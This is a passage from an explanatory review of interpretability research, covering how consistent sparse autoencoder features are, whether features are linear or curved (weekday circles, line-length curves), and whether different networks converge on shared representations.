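If SAEs of every size found parts of one underlying list of features, a longer list could just be more complete. Leask and colleagues tested a more precise version of this idea. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. It usually did when the smaller SAE had no close counterpart to the inserted latent, which means the latent added information the smaller SAE lacked. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where this latent was active,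 the smaller SAE's error rose about twice as much as the larger one's.

Other latents in the larger SAE mostly repeated information that the smaller one already had, and some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". The largest SAE had 98,304 latents, 128 times as many as the smallest, and its reconstruction error was 58% lower. The error fell with every increase in size, and no size stood out as the one at which the list was complete. This resembles Kant's view that there is no lowest kind, but the team tested only these sizes.

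To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 latents from the first. It described each direction with about four entries from a list of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave a language model descriptions of a latent's entries and had it pick that latent's description out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

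This evidence is weaker than the evidence on completeness. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The four wrong answers in each question described random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to pick the right one. Networks may also give related features overlapping directions, as Prieto and colleagues found with words. A direction for Einstein that overlaps with one for scientists could then be decomposed even if the network uses "Einstein" as a single unit.

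Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They doubt that larger SAEs will find them, and they recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

### Different random starts

The list also changes when researchers keep the size fixed and change only the random numbers with which training begins. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both saw the same data in the same order. The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least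 0.7. (Cosine similarity is the overlap between two directions of length 1.)

Two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of them. The shared fraction was lower for larger SAEs and higher after longer training.

Many of the latents that only one SAE found could still be described accurately, although on average their descriptions predicted activations less well than descriptions of shared latents did. One of these latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's list is a useful way to divide up activation space but shouldn't be taken as a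 complete list of the features a model uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that researchers can measure consistency and improve it. They also pair the latents of two SAEs one to one, and propose the average similarity of the pairs as a standard score:

score = (1/n) max Σ |aᵢ · a′ⱼ|,

where aᵢ and a′ⱼ are paired directions of length 1, n is the number of pairs, and the maximum is over all ways of pairing them. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on Pythia 160M, scored 0.80. The most frequently active latents had an average similarity of 0.96 and the rarest 0.51. When a language model rated how similar the descriptions of paired latents were, on a scale from 1 to 10, the most similar pairs of directions averaged 8.3 and the least similar 1.7.

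The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The score of 0.80 is an average similarity, not the share of latents that match. Song and colleagues also used smaller SAEs and reported the settings that gave the highest consistency for each design. The studies do disagree about which design is more stable, since Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty than between TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. The studies differ in too many settings for us to attribute this disagreement to one cause.

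Such comparisons also require each SAE to start from different random numbers. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind researchers that the SAEs in a widely used public collection for the Gemma 2 models all started from the same numbers, which could make their latents look more alike. *Aligned Training* (2026) similarly attributes the apparent stability of one alternative design, the archetypal SAE, to a shared starting point. It also reports a training method that aligns the encoder with the decoder and makes independently trained SAEs more similar.

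### Consistent lists and correct lists

Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem about when a list is unique. A list of directions meets the spark condition at level k if no two different weighted combinations of at most k entries add up to the same activations. If two lists meet this condition and perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of inputs with at most k entries per input, they must be the same except for the order and scale of their entries. TopK SAEs limit the number of active entries to k by design, so Song and colleagues expect them to be consistent. In a small artificial test with 16 known features, three of them active at a time, TopK SAEs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with a sparsity penalty.

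In the example with colours and shapes, k determines which list works. At k = 1, the list of attributes can't reconstruct a red square, so only the combinations work. At k = 2, the attributes meet the spark condition, but the combinations violate it because a red square plus a blue circle gives the same activations as a red circle plus a blue square. So the theorem can single out a list only after someone has chosen k, and in the artificial test the researchers knew the right value.

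The theorem's other requirements are also hard to meet in a language model. It assumes perfect reconstruction of activations, which real SAEs never achieve. Its guarantee of uniqueness also assumes a number of inputs equal to k times the square of the number of ways to choose k entries from the list. For 16,384 latents and k = 3, that is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ inputs, while Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer inputs may be enough in practice, as their artificial test suggests, but then the evidence for consistency comes from experiments, not the theorem.

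Agreement between runs rules out some accidents of training, but it can't reveal an error that every run makes. If the sparsity penalty favours combinations, every SAE may learn "red square", and the lists will agree perfectly on units that the network doesn't use. Conversely, SAEs can disagree with one another even when they recover the true features well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 true features. The SAEs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched one another with only 0.77, because each filled its spare latents differently.

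In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent had a similar one in the other SAEs. The average was about 75%, but few latents were near it. Many reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

The unstable latents were less than half as active as the stable ones and more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Although the individual directions changed from one SAE to the next, together they covered much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that many unstable latents are different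 ways of dividing up a structure that the SAEs find reliably. Researchers could then have good reason to believe the region is real without having one correct list of directions for it. This could happen, for example, with curved representations, which don't divide naturally into separate directions.

### Random networks and random directions

If several lists describe the activations equally well, researchers might choose the one whose latents are easiest to understand. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much this criterion shows about a network. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random instead of learned weights. A language model described what each latent responded to, and the team measured how well each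 description distinguished text that activated the latent from other text.

In many settings, random and trained networks had similar scores, though this was less true of the small models. A control that gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers scored near chance, which shows that the test can give low scores. The scores for random and trained networks were probably similar because text already contains sparse, recognisable patterns, such as individual words, and even a random network preserves some of them. A latent that responds to the word "Tuesday" may have a clear description without showing that the network has learned anything about Tuesdays.

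Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models that the scores didn't capture. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models, as one would expect of more abstract features, but still mostly responded to one or a few words in random models. The scoring result also doesn't apply to every network. Bricken and colleagues could distinguish trained from random one-layer models using similar scoring methods, and other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. So a clear description is weak evidence that a latent matches a learned feature, though a suitable measure can still detect what training has added.

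In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether SAEs could recover known features, then randomised the SAE and left the network intact. For the first test, they created 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right number of latents. When the features differed in frequency, as they probably do in language, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. However, three designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. The SAEs mainly recovered the most frequent features.

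The task was demanding because there were 3,200 features, and the limit that Elhage and colleagues took from compressed sensing allows about 3,150 in this space, ignoring a constant factor. TopK still recovered 99.9% of the features when they were all equally common. In that easier case, one of the other designs explained about 67% of the variation but closely matched only 3 features. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the right list.

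The team then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with part of each SAE held at or near random values. One version kept the directions fixed, while another let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at least 0.8. The second version explained 79% of the variation, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. It scored 0.88 on how well descriptions of its latents predicted their activations, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, and the two did about equally well on a test of editing single facts, such as the country Paris is in.

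These SAEs were less random than they sound. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the SAE had room to learn a lot. Training the directions does help, since an SAE with completely fixed directions explained only 58% of the variation and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on the editing test, where ordinary SAEs scored between 0.72 and 0.74. Korznikov and colleagues say that their results count against the usual ways of evaluating SAEs rather than against SAEs themselves. If an SAE can nearly pass these tests with directions that stay close to random starting points, the tests can't identify the one correct list.

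### What researchers have to assume

Researchers can't identify the correct list of features from activations alone. Suppose activations depend on two independent quantities, size and brightness, which both follow the same bell curve centered at zero. Their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Someone who sees only the activations can't tell whether the network stores size and brightness or these two mixtures. More generally, Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that for any set of two or more independent factors, infinitely many other sets mix all of them and produce data with exactly the same distribution. To recover the original factors, researchers therefore have to assume something about the factors or how the data depend on them.

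Sparsity is one such assumption. If size and brightness were each zero in most inputs, the data would lie mostly along two lines, and the mixtures would no longer fit equally well. SAEs can therefore succeed despite Locatello's result, but only if the network's features are sparse and lie along straight directions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use SAEs to illustrate a point from the philosophy of science, that every explanation depends on a theory the researcher already holds.

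Each SAE design adds its own assumptions. A TopK SAE uses at most k latents for every input, whether the input is a comma or a dense legal sentence. It also discards the smallest latents, which is safe only if features are rarely important when weakly active. Hindupur and colleagues (2025) describe further assumptions and argue that they affect which features an SAE can detect. Two designs may therefore produce different lists because they are built for different kinds of features.

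Explanations also depend on what someone wants to do with them. An engineer who wants a chatbot to be friendlier may need only one latent for tone, while someone who has to guarantee that it never threatens users needs much finer distinctions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that one also has to choose how to measure precision. An SAE that explains 85% of the variation in a layer's activations is precise by that measure, but the remaining 15% could contain a rare feature that matters more to a safety team than everything the SAE has found.

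Some lists can still be better than others. A street map and a metro map of the same city can both be correct, but a map that puts a station on the wrong street is incorrect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its own internal structure, even though the best explanation for a given person depends on that person's concepts and goals.

In the example with colours and shapes, both of the SAE's lists reconstruct the activations perfectly, so researchers have to examine how later layers use the activations, which could show which features the network uses. If a neuron there reads only the first entry of (1, 0, 1, 0), the network uses "red". If another computes ReLU(red + square − 1), the network also uses "red square". A correct account would then include both features, and neither of the SAE's lists would be complete.

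*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends tests of this kind. As in Harding's test for use, researchers remove a latent and check that the corresponding concept, and little else, disappears from the model's output. They also activate the latent alone and check whether the concept appears. If the latent passes, researchers can justify including it in a list of features. But if removing the latent has no effect, the model may still use the concept, because other latents can express it. The review therefore advises researchers to present an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition, and to report how many of them reappear when they train the SAE again.

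## Whether features are separate straight directions

A sparse autoencoder describes every layer as a sum of straight directions because its decoder can't produce anything else, so the features it finds can't show whether the network's own features are straight. Researchers have therefore looked for features that a network uses but that no single direction could represent.

### Weak and strong linearity

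According to the linearity claim, a layer's activations have the form

h = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₙvₙ,

where b is a constant vector, each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and zᵢ is the strength of one feature, which is zero for most inputs. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished two versions of the claim in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses are terms in this sum. In the strong version, all or nearly all of them are.

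Probing and steering both support the weak version. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that found single directions for the latitude of a place, a person's year of birth and the truth of a statement. In steering experiments, researchers shift the activations along a direction and watch the output. In replies to comments on his essay, Smith mentions directions that control whether a chatbot refuses a request, and "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that Anthropic steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge.

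No number of such examples can establish the strong version, because researchers who search with linear tools will mostly find linear features. Smith also argues that a system can act on something without representing it anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it chooses a move because of a search 200 moves deep, there may be no variable that represents the reason. Language models probably don't literally search this way, but the example shows that a computation can depend on something without having an explicit feature for it. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and put "is wrong" in the title.

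*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits linearity differently, into two claims. The first is that the network stores features as terms in the sum, and the second is that a weighted sum of the activations can recover each feature's strength. The pentagon of Elhage and colleagues satisfies the first claim but not always the second, because its readings can be wrong when two features are present. The second claim can also hold without the first, so a successful linear probe doesn't prove that a feature lies along a line.

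### Seven days on a circle

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and place day k at the angle 2πk/7, which puts neighbouring days about 51° apart. Its coordinates are

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). To add j days, rotate the point (x, y) by θ = 2πj/7, which moves it to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ).

Rotating Tuesday's point, (0.62, 0.78), by one day gives (0.62² − 0.78², 2 × 0.62 × 0.78) = (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday. Friday is 4 steps from Monday, so five days after Friday is 4 + 5 = 9 steps from Monday. Seven steps make a full turn, so step 9 is the same point as step 2, Wednesday, and no extra rule is needed for the end of the week.

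A single direction can't represent this arrangement. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, are both at 0.62 along the horizontal axis. Other lines through the centre can give all seven days different positions, but never in calendar order.

A network could also store the days along seven perpendicular directions, one for each day. Every pair of days would then have an overlap of 0, so Tuesday would be no closer to Wednesday than to Saturday, and later layers might need a separate rule for each of the 49 combinations of a day and a number of days to add. On the circle, the overlap falls as days get further apart, from 0.62 for neighbours to −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart.

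Engels and colleagues found circles like this in language models using SAEs. An SAE tends to cover a circle with many latents that have similar directions, so they grouped similar latents and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three of these groups produced circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

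Any two features can share a plane, so the team needed a test for a single feature that is two-dimensional. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test, because they could be two independent features. Real activations rarely fit the definition exactly, so the team measured how closely each group fit. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

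The team then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They moved the activations for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activations to their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations did. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, which is about chance, so finding a circle in a network's activations doesn't show that the network can calculate with it.

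### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

If the circle is continuous, a point between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues saw signs of this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did. Researchers following Kant's principle of continuity would look for such intermediate states. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found little sign of them, working mainly with Llama 3.1 8B.

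Clock times moved the activations at most 6.3° around the circle, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did. When the team moved the activations halfway to the next day and asked the model when a train leaves, the predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* had reported smooth changes in behaviour along the circle, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to steering close to the model's output.

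This partly restores the view of weekdays as seven directions, since each day has its own. But a list of those directions omits how they overlap, and the overlaps contain the calendar order. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous properties such as colour or temperature.

### Unfamiliar arithmetic

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small network adds numbers by rotation. They trained it on addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 20 = 7 because the count starts again at 113. Nobody gave the network a method. The one it learned has three steps, which it carries out for several frequencies ω, each a multiple of 2π/113:

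1. It represents the inputs a and b by the cosines and sines of ωa and ωb.
2. It combines them using identities such as cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb.
3. It scores every possible answer c by cos ω(a + b − c), which is 1 if c is correct.

The network needs several frequencies because a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from the next best. At the lowest frequency, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. At other frequencies, different wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one, so only the correct answer scores highly at every frequency.

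Few people would add two numbers this way, but anyone who knows trigonometry can check each step. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the method a "completely understandable algorithm". So an order can be unexpected and still intelligible. This network was easier to study than most, though, because it had one layer and one task, and the researchers knew the right answer to every problem.

The cosine and the sine are more naturally treated as one feature with two dimensions, although a defender of strong linearity could count them as two linear features. Their squares always add up to 1, so they can't vary independently, and neither alone is enough to identify a number. Engels and colleagues accept that such features are linear in a looser sense, because each lies in a small flat subspace.

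Larger models may store a concept on a circle without using that circle for addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. The model stores August on a circle of twelve months, but it finds the answer by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14 and converting 14 into February, rather than by rotating the circle.

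To show this, the team copied part of the activations from month questions into ordinary sums. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the total the month question required, such as 14, or that total plus 100. It never gave a month. When the team copied in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a month question, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers month questions.

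The addition uses circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, which suit decimal arithmetic. The numbers 4 and 14 are at the same point on the circle with period 10 but at different points on the circle with period 20. Twenty-eight neurons in one layer do much of the computation. Without them, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%.

This result is compatible with the earlier interventions, in which Engels and colleagues changed the day at the point where the model reads it. A model can store a month on a circle without doing the addition there. The team studied only addition in one model, but this is enough to show that researchers can't infer a computation from the shape of its inputs.

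### Counting along a curve

Many documents have lines of limited width, and a language model predicting their text has to predict where each line ends. It receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to keep track of the number of characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

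A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variation in the character count, but the activations don't lie along one direction. Their averages for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in those averages. The probe can still read the count along a line, just as height shows how many steps someone has climbed on a spiral staircase. But moving the activations straight along that line would take them off the curve, as rising straight up would take the person off the staircase.

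Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Along a single straight direction, 42 characters would be hard to tell from 43, while 150 perpendicular directions would take up too much of the layer. The model also has a curve for the line width. Some of its attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text, rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two match when the line of text is nearly full.

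The curve affects what the model does. Replacing its six dimensions with the average for a different count changed the model's prediction about whether to start a new line. Removing the curve's dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

Straight directions can approximate the curve. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents that respond to overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, and two or three neighbouring latents together reproduce the curve closely. The drawback is that this description replaces one rotation with many small interactions, which they call a "complexity tax". But curves are hard to find unless researchers already suspect which quantity the model tracks.

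*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fine-tuned a model to arrange its counts in different ways, to test whether the shape itself helps the model place line breaks. The error was 7.3 characters with an idealised spiral and 8.4 with an evenly spaced line. Training directly on line breaking reduced the error to 4.6, so the spiral is at best part of the explanation for accurate line breaking.

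### Coding by size

Circular and curved features are compatible with a looser version of strong linearity, in which each feature has a few dimensions of its own. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found an exception even to this looser version in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single vector, to memorise a sequence and repeat it.

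The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 dimensions, distinguished the positions in the sequence by magnitude instead of direction. The number 3.72 stores three digits on one line in a similar way. Reading the 7 requires first subtracting the 3, which no projection onto a direction can do. The paper compares this representation to the layers of an onion, because every direction cuts through several layers.

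Networks with 128 or more dimensions learned a separate subspace for each position, as linearity predicts. The experiment shows that the strong claim isn't universally true, but it doesn't show that large language models store anything nonlinearly. Csordás and colleagues add that causal experiments typically intervene only on linear representations, so researchers could easily miss a nonlinear code.

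### What sparse autoencoders leave out

SAEs leave part of a language model's activations unexplained, such as the 15% of the variation that Korznikov and colleagues' ordinary SAE missed. Researchers sometimes call this remainder dark matter, as in the title of *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). If strong linearity is true, the remainder might contain rarer directions that a longer list would include, but curved features would also leave a remainder.

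Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. An SAE covers the circle with n equally spaced directions and uses one latent at a time. A point at an angle φ from the nearest direction leaves an error of length sin φ. The average squared error is

1/2 − sin(2π/n) / (4π/n).

The error is 6.4% of the variation for 7 directions, 1.7% for 14 and 0.4% for 28. (Two latents together could rebuild every point exactly, but the sparsity penalty discourages this.) The error shrinks as directions are added, just as it would if the SAE were finding missing straight features. So the steady improvement that Leask and colleagues measured in larger SAEs doesn't favour either explanation. Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show which is right because, as Smith notes, a large enough SAE could learn a direction for every data point.

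Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial mixtures of known curved shapes in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* An SAE can represent a curve with a few latents that span its subspace, or with many latents that each cover a short stretch. In practice, the SAEs mixed the two, so no single latent revealed the shape. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why SAEs trained from different random starts disagree, since a curve can be divided in many equally good ways. They also think steering with one latent often works poorly because it pushes the activations off the curve. These explanations fit the evidence, but rare straight features could also cause SAEs to disagree.

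The remainder may also include noise that has no effect on the model. To find out, researchers would have to alter the remainder and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Good performance with disordered internals

The features in all the counterexamples so far are still ordered in some way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) raises the possibility that a network can perform well without any such order. The paper criticises "representational optimism", which centres on the belief that internal representations improve as models grow. Its fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to break up the information behind a single concept and mix the pieces with others that should be independent.

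An orderly network that draws a face might use one variable for the size of both eyes. A fractured network calculates each eye separately, and if it is also entangled, the calculation for the left eye affects the mouth. Both networks can draw the same face, but someone who tries to enlarge the eyes in the fractured, entangled one can get one large eye and a crooked mouth. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues more generally that tests on observed data largely fail to reveal such faults, because two networks can produce the same outputs on all of that data and still respond differently to interventions.

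Fractured representations would be a serious problem for safety research. If a model's representation of deception were fractured, a direction that tracked deception in one context could miss it in another, even if each fragment were linear.

The direct evidence comes from small networks that each generate a single image. Kumar and colleagues found much more disorder in conventionally trained networks than in networks evolved through an open-ended search, so the same output can come from very different internals. But a network that draws only one face gains little from a shared variable for eye size, whereas a language model has to reuse what it learns across many contexts. The trained and evolved networks also had entirely different histories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the disorder. The claim that large models are fractured in the same way remains a conjecture.

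Arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B provides some evidence both for and against fracture. The model uses largely the same neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, which counts against it. But Feucht and colleagues also found that the model can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7 or 12, even though it answers most calendar questions that require the same calculation. Its ability to start again after the twelfth month may therefore be tied to calendars, as the hypothesis would predict, or the model may not have learned the notation for modular arithmetic. The team didn't study how the model converts a sum of 14 into February, which is where the answer is most likely to be found.

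## Whether different networks learn the same features

A network's features, whether straight or curved, could be accidents of its training. One way to check is to compare networks. If networks with different designs and random starting weights learn the same features, the cause must be something they share, and an obvious candidate is the world their data describe. The universality claim predicts such agreement.

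### From agreement to the world

The inference from agreement between networks to the world goes roughly as follows:

1. Several networks have learned the same features.
2. They agree more than unrelated networks would by chance.
3. Their designs and random starts differ, so these don't explain the agreement.
4. Of the things the networks do share, the structure of the world explains the agreement best.
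5. So the shared features probably reflect the world.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so it is weaker if other explanations are plausible. Two students who sit far apart in an exam and give the same unusual answer probably have a common source. They may both have understood the subject, or they may have used a textbook with the same misprint. Similarly, different neural networks may learn the same features because they were trained on a shared body of text and images that people made and selected.

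Two networks that learn different features might each have picked up a different part of the same real structure, so the difference doesn't prove that the features are arbitrary.

### Two hypotheses about convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest version of the universality claim. It proposes that networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, so networks trained on either should come to represent that world in the same way.

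They expect this partly because training a network on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Larger networks are also more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one, and networks tend to learn simple solutions rather than complicated ones that fit the data equally well.

Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world of separate events. A network in this world learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. It does this best when the dot product of two observations' vectors (multiply entry by entry and add) equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

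PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often a and b occur together than chance predicts. If "sea" and "gull" each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.05, chance predicts 0.01, so their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. If every event has exactly one photograph and one description, the photographs occur together exactly as often as the descriptions do, so networks trained on either should learn the same dot products.

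In real data, images and text don't match up one to one. Huh and colleagues concede that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and most captions leave out most of the picture. When they made captions more detailed, language and image models agreed more, so missing information probably explains part of the disagreement. In their best example, the distances between colours in language models, and those they computed from how colours occur together in photographs, both roughly match how similar people perceive colours to be.

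John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world is full of systems whose behaviour can be largely predicted from a short summary, and that many kinds of minds will find these summaries. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but soon after a disturbance, its energy, volume and number of particles capture nearly all the information that helps to predict what it will do next. Wentworth takes this to be a fact about the gas, so humans, aliens and AI systems should all arrive at the same few quantities.

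Wentworth makes this precise with two conditions. The parts of a system must be approximately independent of one another given the summary, and any one part must be enough to work out the summary. For two long series of tosses of a bent coin, the coin's bias meets both conditions. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about one series from the other, and either series is enough to estimate the bias. He calls such a summary a natural latent, which is unrelated to the latents of an SAE. His central theorem shows that agents with different models of the same data can translate natural latents between their models. The theorem doesn't establish whether the things we care about, such as whether someone is lying, meet the two conditions, or whether trained networks use the summaries that do.

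### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can't compare two networks' activations entry by entry, because the networks may have different numbers of neurons and nothing makes the fifth neuron in one correspond to the fifth in the other. They can instead compare how the two networks arrange the same inputs. Huh and colleagues use the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each input i, they find the k inputs whose activations are closest to it in network A, do the same in network B, and calculate how many neighbours the two sets share:

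score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where n is the number of inputs. Suppose k is 2. If a cat's neighbours are a lynx and a dog in one network, and a lynx and a sofa in the other, the cat contributes 1/2. To compare an image model with a language model, the team used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, giving the picture to one model and the caption to the other.

Among 78 image models, those that performed well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with image models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. With k = 10, this means the two networks shared an average of 1.6 out of 10 neighbours. Two unrelated networks would have an expected score of k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for 1,024 inputs, so 0.16 is about sixteen times the chance level. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real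 difference.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that two networks have the same features. If one network places all vehicles twice as far from all animals as the other does, every input can still have the same neighbours in both. Rotating all the activations together also leaves the neighbours unchanged, so we can't infer from the score which directions either network uses or what later layers do with them.

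The score also doesn't establish what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariation can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an animal's internal state responds to horses, and also to cows on dark nights. The state might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow on a dark night". Two networks with this pattern of responses would agree perfectly under either interpretation.

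### Correcting for chance

Some of the evidence for convergence came from the way researchers calculated similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examined measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pairwise similarities among inputs in one network with those in another. The CKA score expected by chance rises with the number of dimensions used to represent each input. Larger models use more dimensions, so they can get higher similarity scores even if they are unrelated.

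Deeper models have a similar advantage. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that gives 768 chances to find a high score.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs, so that a picture of a bridge might go with the caption for a frog. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they take the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed and make it the new zero:

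corrected score = max[(score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0].

If τ is 0.2, for example, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, following the method of Huh and colleagues. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with image models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85, but the distances between nearby inputs didn't match across models. There is therefore good evidence that more capable models increasingly represent the same inputs as neighbours, but much less evidence that their overall geometry is converging. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim, about neighbours, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

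*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement about neighbours falls as the number of inputs grows while k, the number of neighbours compared, stays the same. In a small collection, a spaniel's nearest neighbours may be any other dogs, but in a large one they may all be spaniels, so the networks have to agree on much finer differences. An image model and a text model agreed on broad categories nearly as well as two models of the same type did, but agreed less on the order of neighbours within a category. Their scores are also low partly because the method assumes that each picture matches only one caption.

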